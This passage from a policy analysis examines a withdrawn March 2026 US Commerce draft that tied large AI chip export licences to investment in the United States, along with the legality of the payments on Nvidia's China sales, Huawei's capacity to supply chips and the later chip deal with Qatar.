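Another French project, Campus IA at Fouju near Paris, has no published chip count, but its power supply allows a rough estimate. The grid operator RTE (2026) agreed to provide 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. At the power use calculated above, 240 megawatts would support about 95,000 GB300s and 700 megawatts about 277,000, so a single owner of all the chips would cross the 200,000-chip threshold in the second stage. The project's backers include Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that already has a stake in OpenAI's American data centers. Neither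 Reuters nor Bloomberg reported whether an investor could have counted the same American investment towards chips in two countries.

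## Whether an export licence may lawfully depend on investment

No court is known to have ruled on whether Commerce may make a chip licence depend on investment. Most of the legal arguments come from a dispute over Nvidia's sales to China, where the government wanted a share of the money. Congress has barred fees on licence applications, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Neither ban fits the investment condition well, because the buyer's money would have gone into American assets and not to the Treasury. A stronger objection is that Congress allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, and attracting investment may serve neither, but courts have little power to hear it.

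### What the law permits

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the government may use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for either of two purposes. The first is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security. The second is to restrict exports when necessary to "further significantly" US foreign policy or to meet international obligations.

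A longer list of purposes follows, including strengthening the "defense industrial base" and preserving American military superiority. Congress also declared that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing. Attracting foreign capital is not on the list. Under a final clause, the government may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the act's statement of policy.

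Four other provisions matter for the investment condition. The first three come from the U.S. Code and the last from the Constitution.

| Provision | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" | Commerce can attach terms to a licence, including terms for a foreign buyer |
| Fee bar | "No fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application | Commerce cannot charge for submitting, processing or considering one |
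| Court review | "shall not be subject to" the main sections of the Administrative Procedure Act | BIS need not invite public comment, and the usual route for suing an agency is closed |
| Export Clause | "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State" | Even Congress cannot tax exports |

Dong (2026) explains in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that two narrower routes to court remain. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution, or that it plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, thinks the bar on fees meets that second test. In two earlier cases against BIS, the plaintiffs could not point to a specific command that BIS had broken.

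### The payments on chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences to make those sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025). Nvidia's payments applied to sales of its H20 chip.

Nvidia soon warned investors that the arrangement could lead to lawsuits. It also said it might be able to export without paying if the government did not put the policy into law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit*.

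Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told Congress under oath on 2 December 2026 that the administration had expected Nvidia to pay 15 percent of H20 sales. He said he had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) notes that his testimony does not establish whether Nvidia ever paid anything.

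On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the government. This time the administration used a licensing rule and a tariff, which took effect together on 15 January 2026. They work in four steps:

1. Nvidia applies for a licence. BIS reviews applications for H200-class chips case by case, whereas it previously applied a presumption of denial.
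2. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory must test them before export.
3. The importer pays a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country, or $250 million on $1 billion of chips.
4. Nvidia ships the tested chips to China.

The tariff exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, public agencies and most other domestic uses, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both the tariff and the new licensing policy. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) concludes that the two measures together amount to a 25 percent export fee, and that testing the chips in the United States may be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes.

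It is unclear how much the tariff has raised. Lutnick testified in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). Records that a House committee released in November show licences for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send. It was not immediately clear how many reached China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

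### Charging on import and charging on export

The point at which the government collects the money matters because Congress may tax imports, and may let the president impose the tax, but the Constitution bars it from taxing exports. Congress therefore cannot authorize the president to tax exports either.

An import charge still needs a law that authorizes it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law on emergency economic powers does not authorize tariffs. By August, 25 states were suing over the administration's third legal basis for worldwide tariffs, after courts had rejected two others, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026).

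The chip tariff uses a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. It lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that this includes charging fees on them. Dong argues that the H200 tariff doesn't adjust imports at all, because it exempts virtually every chip meant for use in the United States and applies to chips that enter only because BIS sends them there for testing.

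The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) also gives the government's case. The tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and it would not apply to a chip made in the United States for sale to China. On this view, the tariff reduces imports and encourages American manufacturing. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some deference on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have weakened that deference.

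This defence fails if the tariff applies only to chips for export and none of the chips going to China are American-made, because the tariff would then work only as a charge on exports. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether either was true.

The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause to bar more than taxes on the goods themselves. It struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany a shipment, and taxes on marine insurance for export cargo. But it allowed an income tax on a company that mainly exported, because the tax fell on all companies alike.

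The government may also charge exporters a "user fee" for a service, if the fee roughly matches their use of it. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected a supposed user fee on cargo leaving American ports because it "bears the indicia of a tax", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value would be hard to justify as a user fee, since testing an expensive chip presumably costs about as much as testing a cheap one.

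H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China, so they may never have been "exported from any State", a question the Supreme Court has not settled. H200s pass through the United States for testing. This let the government tax them as imports, but it also made it easier for opponents to argue that the charge falls on exports.

The ban on fees is a bigger problem for the H20 payment, which had no tariff law behind it, than for the H200 tariff. Kendler, a former official now at Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority for the H20 payments was "murky" even if they were side deals outside the licensing process. The H200 dispute is about what "in connection with" means. Opponents say the phrase covers a tariff that the government introduced alongside a licensing rule to collect money on the same sales. Defenders answer that the tariff rests on a separate law and does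 not match the licensed exports exactly.

Both conservatives and Democrats have objected to the payments. Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told Fortune (2025) that 15 percent of sales revenue was "about a standard a tax as it comes". In November 2026 two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, began investigating the H200 tariff as a disguised "unconstitutional export tax", according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden and Neal Begin to Investigate Administration Scheme* (2026).

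### Investment compared with a fee or tax

Dong and the Congressional Research Service analysed the China payments, not the investment condition. Applying the same law to the March 2026 draft is an inference, as are the assessments in the last column below.

| | H20 payment | H200 tariff | Investment condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 15% of revenue | 25% of value on import | Unknown |
| Intended recipient | US government | US government | An American project or company |
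| What the payer gets | A licence | Entry for testing, then export | A licence and an investment it owns |
| A fee on a licence? | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |
| A tax on exports? | Doubtful if the chips never enter the US | Arguable | Probably not |

An opponent of the condition could argue that it has the same effect as a fee. To get a licence, the buyer must commit money, perhaps in proportion to the price of the chips, and is worse off if the American investment earns less than the buyer's other options. Dong objects that with the H200 tariff the government is doing indirectly what Congress forbade directly, and the same objection could apply here.

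Dong cites a Supreme Court case that distinguishes fees, which pay for a particular service, from taxes, which raise general revenue. But the investment condition would do neither, because the government would not receive the buyer's money. Many ordinary licence conditions, such as guarding a building or checking customers, also cost money. If every condition that costs money counted as a fee, BIS could hardly attach security terms to a licence.

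Whether the condition is lawful could depend on the form of the investment. A buyer would be much closer to paying a fee if it had to pay into a fund the US government controlled or give the government part of its profits, or if it could pay Commerce a fixed sum instead of investing. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported any such terms.

Even if a court treated compulsory investment as a tax, the Export Clause might not cover chips that travelled directly from Taiwan to India or the Gulf, for the same reason as with the H20s.

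### Investment as a purpose of export controls

The government's best argument for the condition starts with its power to attach terms to licences, which expressly covers foreign buyers. The U.S. Code does not list the permitted terms. Foreign policy is a broad purpose, and an agreement in which another country gets chips and invests in the United States is a normal subject of diplomacy.

The government could also argue that the investment itself serves national security. If a foreign company builds a cluster of 200,000 chips, a cluster of the same size in the United States would help preserve the American lead in computing power. The act requires the president to "maintain the leadership of the United States" in technology when using export controls. For a similar reason, Biden's rule required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

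The licensing rules for H200-class chips are a more recent precedent for economic terms. BIS requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. The total computing power shipped to China must also stay below half of what American customers have received. These conditions protect American buyers as well as restricting China. However, they concern the supply of the controlled chips, whereas matching investment could go into something else.

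The main argument against the condition is that investment does not make an export safer. A sale of 250,000 chips that threatens national security would still threaten it after the buyer purchased a data center in Texas, and a control on a harmless sale is hard to call "necessary". The Reuters version of the draft makes this problem worse because, read literally, it would have let a buyer invest instead of giving security guarantees.

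Other parts of the act also count against the condition:

- **Competitiveness:** Congress told the government to avoid controls that damage American technological leadership. A costly condition could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.
- **Predictability:** The export control system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely". An investment ratio that officials negotiate separately with each buyer is none of these for a company planning a data center.
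- **Foreign investment:** The act treats export controls as a complement to the laws on foreign investment in the United States, and mentions keeping critical technology from certain foreigners. It does not describe controls as a way to attract investment.

The history of the law gives opponents some further support. Excerpts from the State Historical Society of Iowa show that the 1979 export control law named three purposes, which were military security, foreign policy and the need to "protect the domestic economy" from an excessive drain of goods. Congress left the third out of the corresponding passage in the 2018 act. But that purpose dealt with shortages, so it would not obviously have covered an investment requirement either, and the 2018 act has its own language on industry and technology.

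A court would probably read the clause requiring controls to further "all of the objectives" as a ban on using the act for unrelated ends. Taken literally, the clause might defeat most export controls, because few could serve every aim from human rights to military cooperation within NATO.

The security argument is therefore strongest if the buyer must add as much computing power in the United States as it installs abroad, and would not have done so anyway. It is much weaker if the buyer can meet the condition by buying shares in an American company from another investor. Officials left the ratio and the eligible investments unclear, so the draft as reported does little to connect the investment to security.

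Evidence of motive could matter too. Dong uses Trump's remark that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" to show that the H20 payment had no security purpose. An opponent of the draft could similarly cite the administration's wish for leverage in investment talks and the criticism by Saif Khan, a former US official, that the draft served as a negotiating tool.

The purpose objection is serious on the text alone, but the government would have the advantage in court. Judges can still enforce a specific prohibition like the fee bar against BIS, but the investment condition probably complies with it. The condition is harder to reconcile with the limits on purpose, but those limits are general, and judges are reluctant to decide what foreign policy requires.

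### Who could sue

A plaintiff would need to show a concrete injury that the condition caused and a court could remedy. A foreign buyer that had to invest against its wishes or an exporter that lost a sale could probably show this. But both would have a reason not to sue, because the government could refuse the licence if a judge struck down the condition. The Congressional Research Service identifies the same reason in the case of the China payments.

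Dong therefore considers lawsuits by companies that the licences harm, such as rival chipmakers, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, and American buyers who face higher prices or longer waits for chips. Trump's statements suggest that the government would not have licensed the China sales without the payments, so a competitor can trace its losses to the payments. A cloud company competing with a new foreign data centre could make a similar claim against the investment condition, but it would have to show that Commerce would have refused the chips without the investment.

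States would have a harder time suing over the investment condition. Dong suggests that California could sue over the China payments because they reduce Nvidia's taxable income and therefore the state's tax revenue. Under the investment condition, the buyer would bear the cost, and a state where the buyer built a data center might collect more tax.

The cases so far have not reached the main questions. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the fee bar as of March 2026. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued in Delaware that January, arguing that the law prohibits the payments, but they sought access to company records, not an order ending the arrangement. In a separate smuggling case in Houston, a judge required the Justice Department to produce White House communications about the China chip deals, then withdrew the demand, according to Bloomberg Government's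 *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the deals were lawful.

If nobody with standing sues, Congress may settle the matter in practice. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could specify how far officials may consider revenue for the government or stakes in private companies when making export decisions. Lawmakers could also address investment requirements.

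Congress would have had an early chance to object if Commerce had issued the March 2026 draft. The U.S. Code requires the president to notify two committees of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain their "intent and rationale". The final rule would presumably also have had to go to Congress under the law that GAO applied to the non-enforcement order. An investment requirement in an individual licence, like those Commerce issued for exports to the UAE, probably requires neither step.

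## The dispute over the draft and its withdrawal

Commerce withdrew the March 2026 draft eight days after the press reported it and gave no reason. It probably did so because of disagreement inside the administration, since a White House official had publicly disowned the draft. Nobody has said whether the investment condition was part of the problem. The argument for the condition was that the United States could get capital and data centers in return for scarce chips. Critics of the draft disliked bargaining with allies over chips, and there were also reasons to expect delays and a shift by buyers to Chinese suppliers. Production estimates suggest that Huawei could not have supplied a buyer anywhere near the investment threshold, so the concern about Chinese suppliers is weaker than the other two.

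### Fifteen days in review

BIS sent the draft to the White House budget office as a final rule on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Review by that office is normally the last stage before an agency publishes a regulation. The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. Under the plan, BIS would rescind "portions" of Biden's changes, so some of the older rule, perhaps including its controls on model weights, might have survived.

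Bloomberg and Reuters reported the draft on 5 March. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent that day and AMD's fell 2 percent, according to Fudan University. Commerce wrote on X that it was "committed to promoting secure exports of the American tech ...".

The White House was less supportive. A senior official told Axios that the draft did not reflect "what President Trump has said on export controls", or the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI. Another administration official called it "a very, very early set of ideas". That description is odd, because the draft was 129 pages long, was in its sixth version and had been approved by the commerce secretary. The official may have meant that other departments had not yet given their views.

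Their comments were due by 12 March. Commerce withdrew the draft the next day. Eastland (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, that the budget office's website showed only that the review had ended in a withdrawal. A US official told Freifeld, "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft."

The words "remains a draft" allowed for another attempt. A month later, the administration was still considering a more formal approach to chip exports, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics.

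### Possible reasons for the withdrawal

A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to achieve AI supremacy and protect national security. This fits the White House official's remarks, but the former official was also interpreting events from outside.

The timing also suggests that the review led to the withdrawal. Fudan University, drawing on press reports, wrote that several departments were proposing changes. If they wanted a major rewrite, BIS may have preferred to withdraw the draft. Pressure from chipmakers could also have contributed, but the fall in share prices was too small to explain much by itself.

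The White House official did not name the provisions that conflicted with the president's policy. Axios reported that Trump opposed anything resembling Biden's restrictions but saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries. The investment condition fit his view of exports as leverage and had no counterpart in Biden's rule. The worldwide licence requirement most resembled Biden's rule, so it is the likelier cause of the objection. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for five named countries instead of the whole world, which is consistent with this reading.

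On 16 March, three days after the withdrawal, another part of Commerce invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and other AI products for export. Fudan University treats this program as separate from the BIS draft, not as its replacement. The program was closer than the draft to the administration's direction as the White House official had described it, since it started from what American companies wanted to sell.

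### The comparison with Biden's rule

An industry source told Axios that the draft was essentially "diffusion 2.0". Like Biden's diffusion rule, it covered sales almost everywhere, but it was stricter for close allies. Tom's Hardware noted that buyers in Biden's 18 partner countries would have needed clearance for anything above 1,000 GB300s. That many chips fill only 14 racks and cost about $70 million at the rack price used earlier, so the requirement would have applied to fairly ordinary commercial data centers in Germany or Japan.

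Buyers in India or Poland might have seen the draft differently, because Biden's rule put both countries under national caps and press reports on the draft mention no such caps. The industry's label therefore fits the experience of American exporters and their customers in allied countries better than everyone else's.

Saif Khan was a national security official under Biden and now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help the government address the diversion of chips to China and make the largest AI computing sites more secure. But he considered the licence requirements "overly broad, applying globally", which raised the concern that officials wanted leverage over allies more than security.

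The rule's worldwide reach is weak evidence of that motive, because smugglers had already moved to countries without controls, so a security official might want a worldwide rule too. The investment condition is better evidence for Khan's suspicion, because a foreign company's data center in Texas doesn't stop anyone from smuggling the company's chips out of a warehouse in Asia.

The chip-industry analyst Stacy Rasgon objected to linking AI access to trade talks. The link would have exposed chipmakers and their customers to disputes unrelated to chips. A government could have met every security requirement and still had a project delayed by an argument over farm tariffs.

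Others liked the bargaining approach. Nazak Nikakhtar, acting head of BIS during Trump's first term, praised its current head, Jeffrey Kessler, for replacing Biden's national caps with strict, confidential terms for each case, as in the Gulf. She told Bloomberg that this had "threaded the needle in such a beautiful way", according to Transport Topics.

Representative Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, also wanted to build on the Gulf deals. In a letter to Lutnick, Alford (2025) asked for "a stable exporting structure" that would make the United States the most reliable partner. Such stability is hard to combine with confidential terms, since a company cannot plan around conditions it has not seen. The March 2026 draft fixed the thresholds but apparently left the investment negotiable, so it would have provided some stability for smaller purchases and very little for the largest.

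### Capital in return for scarce chips

The argument for the condition is that advanced chips were scarce. Nvidia could barely meet demand within the United States, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. A country that received 200,000 of Nvidia's best chips would be getting something American companies also wanted, so Washington could reasonably ask for matching investment in return. That would bring some of the construction and capital to the United States even when the chips went abroad.

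Kessler had defended the Gulf deals on different grounds in June 2025, telling Congress that such deals would get American chips used around the world and "help cement America's primacy", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. An investment requirement works against that goal if it deters buyers.

A year later, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) made the case for using trade powers to attract money, crediting tariffs imposed on national security grounds with "hundreds of billions of dollars of new investment" in steel, semiconductors and other industries. A tariff gives a company a commercial reason to build in the United States, because goods made there avoid it. But a foreign chip buyer forced to invest would lack that commercial reason, and its only reason to choose a project would be to satisfy Commerce, whether or not the project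 was useful.

The evidence from the Gulf does not show whether the exchange works, because neither government has published how much the UAE invested, let alone how much it would have invested anyway.

American data centers may also be short of electricity rather than money. The Carnegie Endowment expected the United States to struggle to bring enough electricity online for the AI industry's plans, and thought American companies would need sites in countries with available power, such as Australia, Canada and Norway. If so, a foreign fund that pays for a data center in Texas may take a grid connection that an American company would have used. The data center would also need chips from the same short supply. Investing in a power station would avoid the competition for electricity.

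The Carnegie Endowment wanted Washington to use chips to "drive a hard bargain" with the Gulf states and make them stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor sectors, a concession directly related to the reason for controlling chips. It also warned that officials could trade a major strategic technology for minor gains, such as larger foreign purchases of American soybeans. Matching investment falls somewhere between these two concessions, and its value depends on whether the money is used to build anything new.

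### Allies and observers abroad

No allied government appears to have commented publicly on the draft in the eight days before its withdrawal. *Washington* (2026), in the trade publication Capacity, warned a day after the first reports of the draft that it could threaten "digital sovereignty", a country's control over its own computing infrastructure.

Fudan University also argued that American officials would gain so much authority over foreign data centers that these would resemble a US "enclave." It said that security assurances for the largest projects could force allies to choose between sovereignty and computing power, and that the investment condition would draw their capital into the American economy.

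The word "enclave" overstates what Reuters and Bloomberg reported, since inspecting a data center does not mean running it. A Chinese university also has little reason to present American export policy favorably.

European reactions to other American controls give some idea of how governments might have responded. In May 2025 DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, complained that Biden's rule restricted chip exports to certain EU member states. The Atlantic Council described that rule as probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. In June 2026, after Washington had restricted access to the most powerful models of the AI developer Anthropic, the European Commission said such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026).

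These objections were partly about unequal treatment. The March 2026 draft might have treated companies more equally than Biden's rule did, because a Polish company and a German one would have faced the same thresholds. But it would have done so by adding requirements for the German company.

Europe preferred to reduce its dependence on American technology by building more of its own. Draft Commission documents from May 2026 called for stronger European chips, cloud services and AI models, according to Tar and Newman (2026), in *EU should build chips, cloud and AI capacity*. Building that capacity would take years. The preference for European technology makes a wholesale switch to Chinese chips look unlikely.

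### Delay at the licensing office

The draft would have sent many more licence applications to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it was short of staff. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the part of BIS that writes rules and handles licences had left since early 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to Transport Topics. Several people also said that a BIS office for working with allies on export controls was empty, which would have made the rule harder to carry out because it relied on assurances between governments.

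Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. The BIS average in fiscal 2023 was 38 days, but that figure seems to cover licences of every kind, so the comparison is rough. A person familiar with the bureau's operations said that chips bound for allies needed a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer was on a blacklist, and such cases probably take longer than most.

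BIS processed about a quarter fewer licences in 2025. The same person attributed this partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications. The drop in applications could account for more than half of the decline, but it would normally also have shortened the queue.

Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Lutnick often demanded the final say. The person familiar with the bureau denied the account of Lutnick's role and said tighter control from the top had not caused a backlog. If the two men did review licences so closely, a worldwide rule would have added to their work unless they gave up some of that control.

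Inspections would also have needed staff. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and asked for money to increase the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Twenty-five officials could inspect the handful of sites large enough to trigger the investment condition, but they could hardly keep up with every data center of more than 1,000 chips, where Bloomberg's version of the draft also allowed for inspections.

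These problems are a stronger argument against the lower thresholds than against the investment condition. A project with 200,000 chips takes years to plan and could accommodate a few months of talks, but a cloud company trying to add 2,000 chips for a waiting customer might lose that customer's business.

### How much Huawei could supply

American officials had cited the prospect of Chinese competition to argue against export controls before, sometimes on thin evidence. In May 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited a Malaysian project with Huawei's Ascend chips as a reason to repeal Biden's rule. The Malaysian deputy minister who had announced the project then retracted her remarks about Huawei, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

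Huawei had offered older chips in the Gulf and Thailand but had finalized no deals by July 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Saudi Arabia seemed the most open to buying some. A senior US official put Huawei's total production for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while demand in China alone exceeded a million.

Huawei was expanding by the time of the draft. Bloomberg had reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. TrendForce reported that it also planned sales in South Korea and Malaysia. On 2 March 2026, three days before the press revealed the draft, Huawei showed its Atlas 950 computing system outside China for the first time (Huawei, 2026). The system, which links 8,192 chips, was not due on sale until the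 fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*.

Epoch AI later estimated how the two companies compared in 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Speed per chip, low-precision arithmetic | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
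| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4 terabytes a second (Ascend 950DT) | 8 terabytes a second (B300) |
| Approximate price per chip | $20,000 (Ascend 950DT, assumed) | $40,000 (B300) |

If a GB300 performs like a B300, it would take about 1.35 million Ascend 950s to match the speed of 200,000 GB300s. That is 90 percent of the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in the whole year, including older models. Before the draft, McGuire had calculated that 35,000 GB300s had as much processing power as half of the AI chips Huawei produced in China in 2025. By that measure, 200,000 GB300s equal almost three years of production at the 2025 rate.

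Nvidia's B300 would have remained better value than Huawei's Ascend 950DT for buyers who needed raw speed, even at twice the price. On Epoch AI's figures, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. If the investment condition had doubled its price, as Tom's Hardware assumed, the B300 would still have delivered about 1.7 times as much.

Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in work that depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, as generating text with a trained model often does. The two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar, so doubling the price of Nvidia's chip would have made it the worse buy for such work. But Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could make only about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, and Chinese customers wanted them too.

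The small orders that Huawei could realistically have won were the ones the draft restricted least. About 440 GB300s match the computing speed of 3,000 Ascend 950s, and an order for that many GB300s would have qualified for the draft's faster approval, or perhaps for an exemption. Buyers who wanted a few thousand GB300s but did not want to disclose their customers to Washington had the most reason to seek another supplier. Huawei might have filled a few such orders by giving them priority over its customers in China.

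Some officials worried that even small early sales by Huawei would lock in customers, who would buy more once it could make more chips. Kessler warned Congress in 2025 not to "take too much comfort" in China's low production, according to Advisor Perspectives. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, a lag that would have left Washington considerable bargaining power for several years.

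That lead depends partly on the allies the draft would have bargained with. China's chip factories lag because the United States and its partners restrict sales of advanced manufacturing equipment. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that if Washington denied chips to its allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to tighten those restrictions or, at worst, loosen them. Carnegie was considering a near-total American monopoly, a much harsher policy than the March 2026 draft. Neither country would readily help China catch up because of an investment requirement that few of its companies would face. But losing even some of their cooperation on equipment could help Huawei more than the few chip orders it might have won because of the draft.

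## Chip exports after the withdrawal: Qatar, Israel and the November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department is not publicly known to have made any new chip deal or rule depend on investment in the United States since it withdrew the March 2026 draft. It came closest on 23 November 2026, when it agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 chips and pointed to an earlier economic partnership that includes investment. It stated no ratio and did not call the investment a condition. On 19 November, BIS had published a rule that replaced most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences where officials see a risk that Chinese companies will get American chips or rent access to them.

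### The American AI Exports Program

Commerce opened the American AI Exports Program to proposals three days after it withdrew the draft. The program carries out a July 2025 executive order on promoting exports of American AI technology. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, runs it.

Consortia led by American firms had 90 days from 1 April 2026 to propose packages for sale abroad, according to Fudan University. A full package contains AI hardware, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. A "pre-set" consortium must be able to supply all of these and continuously offer its package worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one opportunity that the program has identified and supplies only what that deal needs. For example, if a foreign ministry already had a data center, an on-demand consortium might sell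 it only a model and the software to use it. The commerce secretary selects the consortia after consulting the secretaries of state and energy, among others.

Fudan University describes duties for the sellers but none for the buyer's country, which can receive an offer without investing in the United States or giving Washington security assurances. But it is not clear that the program replaces export licensing, so a buyer in a country that needs a licence might still have to negotiate over the chips in its package.

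The United States benefits mainly by selling more. A country that would otherwise have run Chinese models on Nvidia chips might buy American models and security software along with the chips. Fudan University argues that this also gives Washington indirect influence over computing abroad, because officials choose the suppliers instead of reviewing every project. A buyer would depend more on American companies but would not have to invest in the United States.

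Fudan University expected the idea of matching investment to remain in policy discussions after the draft was withdrawn. Commerce's next large agreement with a Gulf state, eight months later, provides some evidence on whether it did.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Under the Qatar deal, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's current term for AI.

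Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) points out that the total is much larger than the 35,000 chips each that Commerce approved for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. But each of those approvals was for a single company, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE, so they are more fairly compared with QAI's share, which is almost three times as large as either. The whole Qatari deal averages about 140,000 chips a year, less than a third of the 500,000 a year planned for the UAE in May 2025.

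Commerce measured the Saudi and Emirati approvals in GB300s but gave Qatar's limit in "advanced chips". If Commerce is counting actual chips, Qatar's allowance will grow in computing power as Nvidia releases faster models. At the rate of progress Epoch AI found, a chip bought at the end of 2028 would be more than twice as fast as one bought at the time of the deal. Qatar would therefore get more computing power by waiting to buy, which a limit in GB300s would have prevented.

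The security terms cover physical access to the chips, remote access to their computing power, and "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies who its customers are and who owns them. BIS will monitor compliance. The U.S. Department of Commerce did not publish these terms in detail but compared them to those in its earlier deals in the region.

### Whether Qatar had to invest

The Commerce Department said the deal "follows" an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025. The partnership includes direct investment in the United States, but the department did not give its size, a deadline or the share meant for AI. The $1.2 trillion may consist largely of other business, such as Qatari purchases of American goods.

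The text of the chip agreement does not appear to be public, and neither Commerce's announcement nor Morningstar's report mentions reciprocal investment. Qatar may have made a private commitment, since the joint statement with the UAE gave no ratio either. But the White House announced the UAE's promise of matching investment, and no similar promise from Qatar is known.

Qatar could have afforded a match. At the rack price used earlier, 300,000 GB300s would cost about $21 billion, which fits Commerce's description of the exports as worth "tens of billions of dollars". The table shows what a one-to-one match with the chip bill would have required.

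| Chips counted | Approximate cost | Share of the $1.2 trillion partnership |
|---|---|---|
| QAI's 100,000 | $7 billion | 0.6% |
| The American companies' 200,000 | $14 billion | 1.2% |
| All 300,000 | $21 billion | 1.7% |

Qatar could have met even the largest of these sums with investments it had already promised. Commerce could then describe the partnership as a return for the chips without getting any new money, so the mention of $1.2 trillion is weak evidence of a trade.

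The department put more emphasis on what the United States would sell. It cited a $2.4 billion American trade surplus with Qatar in 2025 and predicted that the deal would strengthen American manufacturing. This emphasis on sales also fits how the chips would be divided, since two thirds would go to data centers operated by American companies.

Whether the withdrawn draft would have required investment for the exports to Qatar depends on how BIS would have counted the chips. If it had counted by company, as Bloomberg reported, QAI would have stayed below the threshold with 100,000 GB300s but might have crossed it with the same number of chips more than twice as fast. The American companies would have stayed below it unless one of them took nearly the whole American share in faster chips. If BIS had counted all exports to a country, as the Reuters wording allows, Qatar's 300,000 chips would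 have triggered the condition.

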